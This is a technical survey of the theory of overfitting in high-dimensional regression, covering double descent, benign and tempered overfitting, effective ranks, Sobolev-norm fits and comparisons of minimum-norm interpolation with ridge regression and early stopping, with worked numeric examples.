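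In linear regression with all features present, only the variance peaks, so there is no peak without label noise. With random nonlinear features, the bias also diverges at p = n. Mei and Montanari show this for a noiseless linear target and ReLU units, with three times as many examples as inputs. One explanation is that a limited number of random ReLU features cannot represent a linear function exactly, and the part they miss acts like label noise. Double descent can therefore occur even when labels have almost no noise.

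The formula holds for a fixed positive penalty as the sizes grow, and the penalty is then taken to zero. For the minimum-norm solution, the penalty must go to zero before the sizes grow. Mei and Montanari conjecture that both orders give the same result but do not prove it.

### Assumptions, and the gap to trained features

For correlated features, the main theorem of Hastie and colleagues assumes the following:

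- The labels are a linear function of the features plus independent noise.
- Each feature vector is a fixed linear transformation of independent random numbers without very heavy tails.
- The variances along all directions stay between fixed positive limits.
- The ratio p/n is neither extremely large or small nor close to 1.

The theorem guarantees only an error of order n^(−1/7), which is still 0.1 for ten million examples. The formulas are much more accurate in practice, and the simulations by Hastie and colleagues with 200 examples follow the predicted curves closely. The result Montanari presents also covers models with infinitely many features, provided their variances decrease suitably.

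It is less clear how far the agreement between nonlinear features and simple random ones extends. Hastie and colleagues do not expect this agreement when the inputs have few dimensions. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) identifies failures of it for random features when the sizes grow quadratically instead of in proportion.

Training the hidden layer is a more basic departure, because the features then depend on the labels. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) cites work showing that a single gradient step on the first layer can break the equivalence with Gaussian features. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) constructs new equivalent models for this case. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), feature learning changes how bias and variance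 respond to a small ridge penalty. These analyses cover only simplified networks or the beginning of feature learning.

Montanari gives an example of how much fixed features can miss. Suppose the true function is a single neuron with d inputs and a smooth, increasing activation function. Training one neuron of the same kind recovers it from on the order of d log d examples. A very wide network in the lazy regime also fits the training data, but with far fewer than d² examples it learns only the linear part of the neuron's response. For 100 inputs, d log d is about 460 and d² is 10,000. The formulas in this section correctly predict the wide network's error, but they cannot be used to show that a network with trained features would have recovered the neuron.

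## Proofs of when fitting noisy labels is harmless and when it is harmful

The exact formulas hold in the limit where the number of parameters p and the number of examples n grow in proportion. In that limit, a minimum-norm fit to noisy labels always has some excess risk, because the variance never reaches zero. Overfitting is benign when the model fits every noisy label exactly and its excess risk still tends to zero as n grows. This can happen in linear regression, but only if p grows faster than n and the variances of the inputs follow a particular pattern. Other proofs show that minimum-norm fits in a fixed number of dimensions often keep a constant error, or do even worse.

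### How weak directions absorb the noise

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs vary independently along 100,010 perpendicular directions. The true labels depend only on ten of these directions, each with variance 1. The other 100,000 directions, called the tail, each have variance 0.001.

The tail part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. The tail parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.3 in size. The matrix XXᵀ of inner products between training inputs is therefore close to the matrix for the ten signal features alone plus 100 times the identity. Ridge regression with penalty λ adds λ times the identity, so on the signal features the minimum-norm solution behaves like ridge regression with λ = 100 and keeps about 91% of each signal weight.

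Ten features cannot fit 1,000 noisy labels exactly, so the tail fits the remaining residual at each training input. The tail part of a new input is almost perpendicular to all the training inputs, so each training residual changes the new prediction by about 0.3% of its size, with a random sign. The 1,000 contributions add up to about 0.1σ, which raises the squared error by about 0.01σ². The fitted function is a ridge predictor with a narrow spike at each training input, and new inputs almost never land on a spike.

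In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro fix the signal features and the total variance of the tail, and let the number of tail features go to infinity. They prove that, in this limit, the minimum-norm solution has exactly the same expected test error as ridge regression with λ equal to the total tail variance. If this total grows more slowly than n, the excess risk tends to zero.

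### Effective ranks and the risk bound

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this picture into a general condition. As before, τ₁ ≥ τ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the principal directions, now in decreasing order. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

rₖ = (τₖ₊₁ + τₖ₊₂ + …) / τₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (τₖ₊₁ + τₖ₊₂ + …)² / (τₖ₊₁² + τₖ₊₂² + …).

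Both rₖ and Rₖ measure how many directions share the remaining variance about equally. They equal m when m directions have equal variance, and are close to 1 when a single direction dominates. In general, Rₖ lies between rₖ and rₖ².

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. The directions after k* form the tail. Bartlett and colleagues prove that label noise raises the excess risk by about

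σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where R is the effective rank Rₖ at k = k*. Their upper and lower bounds agree up to constants. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R comes from the tail. Let T be the total tail variance. Fitting the label noise adds a weight in each tail direction i. This weight is about 1/T times a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes its label noise multiplied by its input's coordinate in direction i. The weight has variance nτᵢσ²/T², so it adds nτᵢ²σ²/T² to the error on new inputs, whose variance in that direction is τᵢ. Summing over the tail gives σ²n(τₖ₊₁² + …)/T², which is σ²n/R.

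Tsigler and Bartlett later proved a sharper bound for the signal, which Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, restate. It uses an effective penalty λ̃ = T/n. If βᵢ is the true parameter along direction i, the excess risk is at most a constant times

λ̃²(β₁²/τ₁ + … + βₖ²/τₖ) + (τₖ₊₁βₖ₊₁² + …) + σ²(k/n + n/R), with k = k*.

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal in the strong directions. The second is the error that would result if all signal in the tail were lost. An explicit ridge penalty increases λ̃ by the penalty divided by n.

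The table compares the example above with one in which the tail has the same total variance but far fewer directions.

| Quantity | 100,000 tail directions of variance 0.001 | 2,000 tail directions of variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tail variance T | 100 | 100 |
| Effective penalty T/n | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effective rank R of the tail | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| k*/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n/R | 0.01 | 0.5 |
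| Cost of the noise, up to constants | 0.02σ² | 0.5σ² |

For a signal of length 1, the later bound gives a contribution to the error of about 0.01 in both cases, while the original bound by Bartlett and colleagues gives about 0.33.

The figure of 0.5σ² is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the bound covers the smaller tail only if an unspecified constant is at most 2. Zhou and colleagues give an exact result for Gaussian inputs that can be used as a check. The best exact fit that anyone could choose, even knowing the true parameters and all the variances, has an expected excess risk of nσ²/(p − 1 − n), which is 0.99σ² with the smaller tail and 0.01σ² with the larger one. With 2,000 tail directions, therefore, the harm comes from fitting the noise exactly, and no other rule for choosing among the exact fits would avoid it.

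These bounds hold for any finite n and p, unlike the formulas for the proportional limit, but they leave the constants unspecified. Like those formulas, they assume that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and that the inputs are built from independent coordinates. The bounds also assume that these coordinates have light tails.

### Which patterns of variance are benign

The tail's total variance must be small compared with n, or the effective penalty would shrink the signal too much. But many more than n directions must share that variance about equally, or fitting the noise would harm predictions.

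When the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances, very few patterns of variances meet both conditions. Suppose the variances follow a power law, τₖ = k^(−a) with a > 1. The variances beyond direction k sum to about k^(1−a)/(a − 1), so rₖ is about k/(a − 1). This reaches a multiple of n only when k is proportional to n, so k*/n does not tend to zero. If a is 1 or less, the total variance is infinite.

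Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign in a narrow gap between these cases, where the variances are proportional to 1/(k lnᵇ(k + 1)) with b greater than 1. Even then, their bound implies that the error due to the noise falls only in proportion to 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million halves it.

Benign overfitting is much easier when the number of dimensions is finite but grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues consider p directions whose variances fall exponentially, and add the same small amount ε to each variance, as measurement noise in the inputs might. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance pε grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small. If pε is too small, many of the exponentially falling variances are large relative to it, and k* becomes a sizeable fraction of n.

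### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting that is not benign can still be tolerable. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) proposed three classes, which Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, describe and refine. As n grows, the excess risk

- tends to zero when overfitting is benign,
- stays between positive, finite limits when it is tempered,
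- grows without limit when it is catastrophic.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. With many examples, the closest input has nearly the same true value as the new one, so the prediction error comes almost entirely from the independent noise in their two labels. The squared test error is therefore about 2σ², twice the best possible. Mallinar and colleagues observed tempered behaviour in simulations with neural networks, so the theory of benign overfitting may describe a more favourable case than is usual.

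### Smooth fits in a fixed number of dimensions

When the dimension d is fixed, the training inputs get closer together as their number n grows, so a spike that fits a noisy label must become narrower to avoid affecting predictions at new inputs. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that minimising certain smoothness norms does not make the spikes narrow enough.

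A Sobolev norm measures a function and all its partial derivatives up to order k. For each of these it takes the integral of the absolute value to the power q, then the qth root, and it adds up the results. Karhadkar and colleagues consider every exact fit whose norm is at most A times the smallest possible. They prove that, with high probability, its excess risk is at least

C · A^(−qd/(kq − d)),

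where the positive constant C does not depend on n. For example, with d = 3 and q = k = 2, the exponent is −6. Allowing twice the minimum norm lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of 64, but it still does not vanish as n grows.

The proof compares the width of the spikes with the spacing between training inputs, which is about n^(−1/d).

1. One way to fit the data is to place a separate bump on each training input, about as wide as the distance to the nearest neighbour. This limits the norm that a minimum-norm fit can have.
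2. A fixed fraction of the training inputs have labels far from the true value and no very close neighbour.
3. A function with a limited norm cannot change too fast. Around most of these inputs, it stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the spacing.
4. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n, and the number of balls is of order n. Together they fill a fixed share of the input space.

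The proof covers only smoothness orders k between d/q and 1.5d/q. When q = 2 and d is 1 or 2, no whole number lies in this range. The theorem therefore does not apply to the natural cubic spline, which a wide ReLU network learns when the input is one-dimensional. The value of C is also unknown, so the theorem rules out benign overfitting but does not quantify the harm.

Several earlier papers reached the same conclusion for kernel regression. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite Haas and colleagues (2023), who showed that an exact kernel fit with a suitable bandwidth can approach the best possible error in fixed dimension. The two results are compatible because the theorem about Sobolev norms applies to a norm that stays fixed as the data set grows. Karhadkar and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large data sets might do better if training stopped before they fit the data exactly.

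### Spikes in one-dimensional ReLU networks

Joshi and colleagues study the norm of all the weights and biases in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. No kernel can reproduce this norm. The network can be as wide as necessary and includes an unpenalised straight line. The training inputs are uniform random points between 0 and 1, and the labels are noisy.

The minimum-norm network does not always join neighbouring points with straight lines, because using fewer bends can give a smaller norm. Suppose four neighbouring points have inputs 0, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2 (in some small unit) and labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the network's function bends the other way on both sides of this group, it follows the two steep outer lines until they meet. The network then predicts 6 at the midpoint, whereas joining the points with straight lines would give 1.

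The height of such a spike is roughly the middle gap divided by the longer of the two outer gaps. The chance that both outer gaps are shorter than a small fraction t of their typical length is about t², and the spike is then about 1/t high. If the error measure is the average of |error|^q, the spikes contribute an amount proportional to the integral of t^(−q) × 2t from t = 0 to 1, which is 2/(2 − q) for q below 2 and infinite for q = 2.

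The behaviour therefore depends on the error measure. Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for 1 ≤ q < 2, which includes the absolute error, but catastrophic for the squared error. "Catastrophic" may overstate the practical damage, since by the calculation above, the squared error seems to grow only about as fast as ln n.

Smaller changes to the problem also change its class. If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, a spike can at most double the height of the fit, and overfitting is tempered for every q. It is also tempered for straight lines between neighbouring points, which have minimum norm when the penalty leaves out the biases. Averaging over training sets, however, makes even the absolute error infinite, because the fit extends the line through the first two points to the edge of the interval, and that line can be extremely steep. Mallinar and colleagues' definition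 uses this average, so under it the absolute error would also be catastrophic.

A learner that balances the training error against the norm avoids all these problems, and under mild conditions its error approaches the best possible. It is less clear whether gradient descent without a penalty produces the same spikes as the exact minimum-norm solution. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which it produces spikes, but the implicit regularisation of networks trained this way is not well understood for regression.

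### Norms other than the Euclidean

Optimisers such as Adam can favour solutions that are small in a norm other than the Euclidean norm. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) study when such solutions overfit benignly for the ℓ_q norms. The ℓ_q norm raises the absolute value of each coordinate to the power q, adds the results and takes the qth root. The Euclidean norm has q = 2, and q = ∞ gives the largest absolute coordinate. As before, the target depends on a few signal features, and m tail features each have variance s². All features are independent with light tails, but they need not be Gaussian.

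The proof first asks how large the tail weights must be to fit a given vector z of residuals. For any q above 1, and with enough tail features, the smallest possible norm is about

‖z‖ / (s·m^(1 − 1/q)), up to a constant that depends on q.

Here ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z, whichever norm is used for the weights. When using the tail adds enough to the weight norm, the minimum-norm solution keeps ‖z‖ small. It is therefore close to the least-squares fit on the signal features, which recovers the signal, and the tail fits the noise.

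However, the minimum-norm solution predicts poorly if the tail can fit the labels with too small a norm. This happens if we minimise the largest coordinate instead of the Euclidean norm on the data from the first example, with σ = 1 and ten true weights of 0.32 each. By the approximation above, with its constant for Gaussian features, the tail alone could fit all the labels with no coordinate above about 0.018. No coordinate of the minimum-norm solution can exceed this, so each signal weight is at most 0.018 instead of 0.32. The excess risk is at least 0.89, compared with 1 for always predicting zero and about 0.03 for the Euclidean solution on the same data. For the largest-coordinate norm to do well, the tail variance would have to be far below 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.001.

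For q between 1 and 2, the proof requires many more tail features than in the Euclidean case, far above n^(q/(2(q − 1))). With 1,000 examples, that bound is about 32,000 for q = 1.5 and 3 × 10¹⁶ for q = 1.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Unlike the Euclidean norm, these norms can also find a sparse signal when all the features have equal variance. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) analyses this case for q between slightly above 1 and 2. When only a few true weights are nonzero, the error from losing part of the signal is at most about p^(2q − 2)/n^q, up to logarithmic factors. The error from noise is about n/p, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially in 1/(q − 1). With n = 10,000, p = 100,000 and q = 1.5, both quantities are 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With q = 2, the signal term would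 be 100, which is too large to guarantee anything. Lowering q makes the signal easier to find but increases the error from noise.

At q = 1, whether fitting noisy labels is harmful depends on the distribution of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs of equal variance and a sufficiently sparse target, the excess risk is close to σ²/ln(p/n). Wang and colleagues proved this in 2022, contradicting an earlier conjecture that the error would not vanish. Kur and Pathak (2026) rederive the result by geometric methods in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, a companion paper with the same main title. The excess risk falls so slowly that it is still about 0.14σ² with a thousand times as many features as examples, and about 0.07σ² with a million times as many.

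Barzilai and Shamir show that the result can fail when the inputs are not Gaussian. In their counterexample, a single signal feature takes the values 1 and −1, and the remaining tail features take the values s and −s. There are so many tail features that every pattern of signs across the training examples occurs in at least one of them. The smallest norm of tail weights that fits the residuals is then proportional to the largest residual instead of their Euclidean length. The signal weight therefore adjusts to a few extreme noise values, and for a suitable noise distribution the excess risk is at least σ²(ln n)/9 with probability at least one fifth.

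This counterexample requires more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, which is about 42 million for 20 examples, and its lower bound exceeds σ² only when there are more than 8,100 examples. A theorem in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) implies that overfitting is benign for Gaussian inputs with the same variances and dimension. The counterexample is therefore more a warning about relying on Gaussian proofs than a description of a realistic data set.

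### Whether a bound on the norm explains the success

The proofs of benign overfitting so far analyse one particular solution. Learning theory more often uses uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every predictor in a class at once. Such a bound for the class of all predictors with a small norm would show that the small norm itself is responsible for the good predictions.

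Zhou and colleagues prove that the simplest version of this argument fails, even in their ridge-like setting where the minimum-norm solution is nearly optimal. Fitting the noise gives the solution a squared norm of about σ²n/λ, where λ is again the total tail variance. Other vectors of the same norm can point in the direction where the sample variance of the inputs differs most from their true variance. That direction mixes signal and tail features, and the difference is of order √(λ/n). Multiplying it by the squared norm shows that the largest gap between training and test error grows at least like √(n/λ), which tends to infinity.

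Narrowing the class to solutions that the algorithm would typically produce doesn't solve the problem if the bound covers gaps in both directions. Reversing the signs of all the tail features gives an equally likely training set. The solution for the reversed set fits the signal well, but on the original examples it adds the negative of the noise. Its training error there is about 4σ² and its test error is about σ², a gap of about 3σ². A two-sided bound must be at least this large, even though the predictor is harmless because its test error is the smaller of the two.

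Zhou and colleagues then restrict the class to predictors that fit the training data exactly and have a norm at most α times the minimum. In their setting, the worst test error in this class tends to α²σ², which is the best possible error when α = 1. A norm 10% above the minimum allows a test error of up to 1.21σ². An exact fit and a small norm together therefore guarantee good predictions, although neither does so alone. The result also covers algorithms that only come close to the minimum norm.

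Koehler and colleagues extend this to general linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every exact fit with norm at most B has a test error of at most

(1 + a small term) × B²T/n,

where T is again the total tail variance. They also prove that the minimum norm is at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives a test error of about

(σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))².

As T/n tends to zero, this bound tends to σ², and the argument recovers the benign overfitting theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The factor in front of B²T/n has to tend to 1, because even a factor of 2 would give a bound of 2σ². An older bound of the same form, for general data, had a factor of 200,000 ln³n.

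The new bound explains the limit better than it predicts the error for a given data set. In the first example, with σ = ‖β‖ = 1, the last formula gives 1.73, while the actual test error is about 1.03. The small terms also involve constants of up to 66, and with a constant of 66 the theorem would not apply to 1,000 examples and ten signal directions.

A norm-based bound is of little use when fitting noisy labels exactly is harmful. In the Sobolev example with d = 3 and q = k = 2, the proof by Karhadkar and colleagues allows the squared minimum norm to grow like n^(4/3). If it does grow that fast, B²/n grows like n^(1/3), and the bound weakens as n increases.

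Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for many non-Gaussian inputs in the Euclidean case, but they do not prove it. They also describe deep neural networks as a remaining challenge.

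## Proofs comparing minimum norm with ridge and early stopping

Even when fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm, it can be worse than stopping short of an exact fit, as ridge regression and early stopping do. Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, and early stopping approaches it as the number of steps grows. A perfectly tuned penalty or stopping time therefore cannot do worse than the minimum-norm solution. The size of the improvement depends largely on the direction of the true parameters β.

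### A signal with no preferred direction

Suppose β is equally likely to point in any direction. Its coordinate along each singular direction vᵢ then has mean zero and variance b² = ‖β‖²/p, and the expected squared error of ridge regression along vᵢ is

(λ²b² + sᵢ²σ²) / (sᵢ² + λ)².

The term λ²b² comes from shrinking the signal, and sᵢ²σ² comes from the label noise. The slope of this expression in λ has the same sign as λb² − σ², so every direction has the same best penalty, whatever its singular value:

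λ = σ²/b² = pσ²/‖β‖².

The excess risk is a weighted sum of these errors plus a null-space part that λ does not affect, so this penalty also minimises the total. The slope of the excess risk at λ = 0 is negative whenever the labels are noisy, so a small positive penalty then beats the minimum-norm solution in this setting.

When the features have equal variance, the same penalty is best for any fixed β. Hastie and colleagues give the resulting risk in the proportional limit, and the table applies their formula to the earlier example with r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

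| γ | Excess risk, minimum norm | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 1.81 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Tuning the ridge penalty λ removes the double descent peak because the ridge multiplier sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ) never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small the singular value sᵢ is. At γ = 1.1, the minimum-norm solution, which has no penalty, has more than five times the risk of tuned ridge. The two risks are almost equal at γ = 10, where neither method recovers much of the signal.

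Tuning the ridge penalty can also change which model size is best. When the unobserved share of the signal is 1/(1 + γ), the minimum-norm solution has its lowest risk, 4.62, near γ = 5.4. By the same formulas, tuned ridge regression has its lowest risk, about 4.16, near γ = 1.4, where the minimum-norm risk is about 10.6.

The best penalty depends on σ² and ‖β‖, which are unknown in practice. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the error by predicting each training example from a fit to all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for equal-variance features and a randomly directed β, choosing the penalty this way gives the same limiting risk as the best penalty. They also give a shortcut for the minimum-norm solution, whose leave-one-out error on example i is the ith entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by the ith diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. This gives an estimate of an exact fit's test error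 without refitting, even though its training errors are all zero.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The result changes when β points in directions where the inputs vary a lot. *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) simulates a model in which all p features are correlated and contribute equally to the label. β lies entirely along one direction, which has variance 1 + 0.1p, and every other direction has variance 1. With 64 training examples and a signal variance ten times the noise variance, the best penalty was positive for small p, reached zero at about 600 features and was −150 at 1,000.

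A negative penalty λ in the multiplier sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ) makes the solution longer than the minimum-norm one, and it overshoots the training labels. λ has to stay above minus the smallest nonzero sᵢ², where the multiplier becomes infinite.

Increasing the solution's norm helps here because the weak directions already act as a ridge penalty. With 1,000 features, the 999 weak directions have a total variance of 999 and shrink the signal about as much as a penalty of that size would. The minimum-norm solution keeps only about 87% of the signal's weight, and a negative λ restores some of the rest, which lowers the excess risk slightly. With σ² = 1, the ridge formula of Hastie and colleagues, extended to negative penalties, gives an excess risk of about 0.289 at λ = 150, 0.257 at λ = 0 and 0.243 at λ = −150.

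Smaller models differ because a small penalty λ affects their bias differently. The penalty reduces variance in proportion to λ. If the columns of X are linearly independent, the unpenalised fit has no bias, so the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ² and some positive penalty always helps, as Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proved in 1970. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution already underestimates the signal. If β lies in high-variance directions, more shrinkage adds to this error, and the squared bias also grows in proportion to λ. Kobak and colleagues show that in their model this increase outweighs the fall in variance when p is large enough and n stays fixed.

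Like Zhou and colleagues, they prove that many weak noise features act as a ridge penalty equal to their total variance. In a simulation with 50 real features and 64 examples, the best ridge penalty was 31. Adding about 200 noise features with a total variance of 31 gave an error very close to the ridge error. When each noise feature instead had variance 1, adding too many of them made the best explicit penalty negative.

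Even when the weak directions cause too much shrinkage, a negative penalty may not reduce the risk, because those directions must also absorb the label noise. Consider the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, ten signal features and a total tail variance of 100, and let σ = ‖β‖ = 1. For the signal features alone, the best penalty would be 10. If ten million tail directions share the variance, the best explicit penalty is about −65, which lowers the excess risk from 0.017 to 0.011. With only 100,000 tail directions, the best explicit penalty is slightly positive, about 10, because a smaller total penalty would increase the error from noise in the tail.

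In the latent-space model, where the labels depend on a few hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that the best non-negative penalty tends to zero when γ is large, even with noisy labels. Near γ = 1, a positive penalty still helps. The test error falls steadily as the model grows if the best penalty is used at each size.

### Stopped gradient descent against ridge

Gradient descent stopped after t steps shrinks the signal less in every direction than ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηt). The tradeoff is higher noise variance, which in any direction is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

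When β has no preferred direction, the errors in separate directions simply add up, so the risk of stopped gradient descent is at most 1.69 times the ridge risk. Ali and colleagues proved this in their work on early stopping, but could not say whether a similar bound holds for prediction with every β. Wu and colleagues prove that one does, with an unspecified constant in place of 1.69. For every penalty λ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk within that constant of ridge regression's. The theorem assumes that

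- the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise;
- the inputs are built from independent coordinates with light tails;
- the variance of the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance;
- the coordinates of β along the principal directions are random and uncorrelated, for example because their signs are random;
- the step size is at most 1/s₁².

Wu and colleagues describe the randomness of β as a technical convenience. The limit on the signal matters more, because the proof uses it in the first of two cases. If label noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the excess risk of ridge regression, gradient descent is stopped before its first step and predicts zero. Its excess risk is then the variance of the signal, which the assumption limits to a multiple of σ². Otherwise, gradient descent is stopped at t = 1/(ηλ), where a new upper bound on its risk matches a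 known lower bound for ridge regression.

The reverse comparison fails, because ridge regression can be worse by a power of n even with the best penalty. Ridge regression needs a fairly large λ to keep noise out of the weak directions, but that λ also removes some signal from the strong directions. This loss of signal shrinks only like a power of λ/s², whereas the loss under gradient descent shrinks exponentially.

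Wu and colleagues quantify the gap between gradient descent and ridge regression for variances τₖ that fall like k^(−a), with the sum of βₖ²/τₖ^(2r − 1) bounded. A larger r means the signal is more concentrated in the strong directions. For a = 2 and r = 3, the worst-case risk falls like n^(−0.92) for gradient descent and no faster than n^(−0.80) for ridge. With a million examples, the difference is roughly fivefold, ignoring constants. For r up to 1, both methods achieve the best possible rate.

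### A weaker comparison that covers other losses

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, compare the two methods for any smooth convex loss f. Each step of gradient descent reduces the squared distance to an arbitrary reference point z by at least 2η times the amount by which the new loss exceeds f(z). Adding up T steps from a start at zero gives

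f(w_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖w_T − z‖²) / (2ηT).

It follows that, with λ = 1/(ηT), the value of f(w_T) + (λ/4)‖w_T‖² lies between the minimum of f(w) + (λ/4)‖w‖² and the minimum of f(w) + λ‖w‖². In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, let f be half the squared error. Two steps of size 0.1 reach (0.75, 1.5), where the value is 4.30, between the two minima of 4.17 and 8.33.

Paik and colleagues use the inequality to bound the prediction error at the training inputs for linear, logistic and Poisson regression, even when the assumed model is wrong. In d dimensions, with the parameter norm limited to B and noise of scale σ, the excess risk of both gradient descent and ridge regression is at most of order Bσ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The bound for gradient descent is half the one for ridge regression, but both are only upper bounds, so unlike the theorem of Wu and colleagues, they don't establish that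 either method is better.

In the accompanying simulations, the lowest risks of the two methods were close in every setting, and neither was consistently better. The researchers drew the true parameters independently from the same distribution, so the signal had no preferred direction. Tuned ridge regression is hard to beat in linear regression with such signals, so the simulations do not conflict with the large gaps that Wu and colleagues prove for concentrated signals.

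### A single pass through the data

Wu and colleagues also study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with a decaying step size. A single pass limits progress in the weak directions, so the method performs poorly when much of the signal lies there. For a = 2 and r = 0.1, its worst-case risk falls like n^(−0.20), compared with n^(−0.29) for gradient descent.

The single pass can also have a lower excess risk than gradient descent by a power of n. In a construction based on benign overfitting, one feature with variance n^(−0.9) contains the whole signal, which has variance 1, and at least n² − 1 other features share a total variance of about 1. Gradient descent then has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while the single pass has an excess risk of order (log n)/n.

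The difference comes from reusing examples. As gradient descent fits the training set, the weak features fit part of each label, and the residuals vanish before the signal weight is large enough. In a single pass, every example is new, and its weak features are almost perpendicular to those of earlier examples. Its residual therefore still contains all the signal the model is missing, and the signal weight keeps growing. The single pass can therefore beat the minimum-norm solution even without label noise.

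However, the advantage appears only at enormous sample sizes. With a million noiseless examples, the minimum-norm solution keeps about 80% of the signal weight and has an excess risk of about 0.04. The single pass, with the step sizes in the theorem, has barely begun to learn the signal and has an excess risk of at least 0.75. By the same calculation, it overtakes the minimum-norm solution at around 10³⁰ examples.

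Such constructions need many weak directions with a large total variance. Wu and colleagues prove that if the variances fall quickly and without large gaps, as in exponential and power-law patterns, well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than the single pass.

Neural-network training usually makes several passes over the data. When the data are reshuffled, this kind of training includes a single pass as a special case and approaches gradient descent as the step size shrinks. With ideal tuning, it therefore performs at least as well as either method. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it can outperform both.

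### Early stopping and the minimum-norm end point

Wu and colleagues summarise their main result as implicit regularisation dominating explicit regularisation. The implicit regularisation in their theorem comes from stopping gradient descent at a well-chosen time, not from the minimum-norm solution it eventually reaches. The minimum-norm solution is ridge regression with λ = 0, so it can never beat ridge regression with the best penalty. In the equal-variance example at γ = 1.1, the minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of 10.45. Gradient descent stopped at the right time has an excess risk of at most about 3.35, which is 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty. The stopping time has to be tuned, just as the penalty does.

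Another of their theorems bounds the benefit of early stopping. For inputs with symmetric distributions, the excess risk at any stopping time is at least a constant fraction of the minimum-norm solution's squared bias plus the variance of ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηt). Stopping early can therefore greatly reduce the variance, but it can't reduce the bias by more than a constant factor. It helps little when many weak directions already keep the variance low.

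Gradient descent with small steps also cannot reproduce the effect of a negative penalty, because it approaches each label component from below. With a step size between 1/s₁² and 2/s₁², it overshoots in the strongest directions and oscillates around the solution. If ηs² = 1.5, for example, the component is at 150% of its target after one step and 112.5% after three. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent with such step sizes would match ridge regression even when negative penalties are allowed, but have not proved it.

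## Experiments with linear and kernel models

The proofs do not show how often real data meet their favourable conditions. Experiments with linear and kernel models are the clearest way to find out, because researchers can compute the minimum-norm solution directly with linear algebra. They therefore know which of the many exact fits they are testing, which would be uncertain with a trained neural network.

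### Networks with a pseudoinverse output layer

In the late 1980s, researchers began to train some neural networks without gradient descent, by fixing the hidden layer and computing the output weights in one step with the pseudoinverse. Wettschereck and Dietterich cite the speed of this training as one attraction of radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit measures how close the input is to a stored centre.

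Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, report that a pseudoinverse classifier can do very well on its training examples and still generalise poorly. They relate this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which agrees with the later explanation based on very small singular values.

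According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical account of the error peak at p = n in 1990, and Duin found similar curves on real-world data in 2000. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the peak error as 0.5, which for two classes is no better than guessing. Linear support vector machines, which maximise the margin, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. They only have to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, not match its label's exact value.

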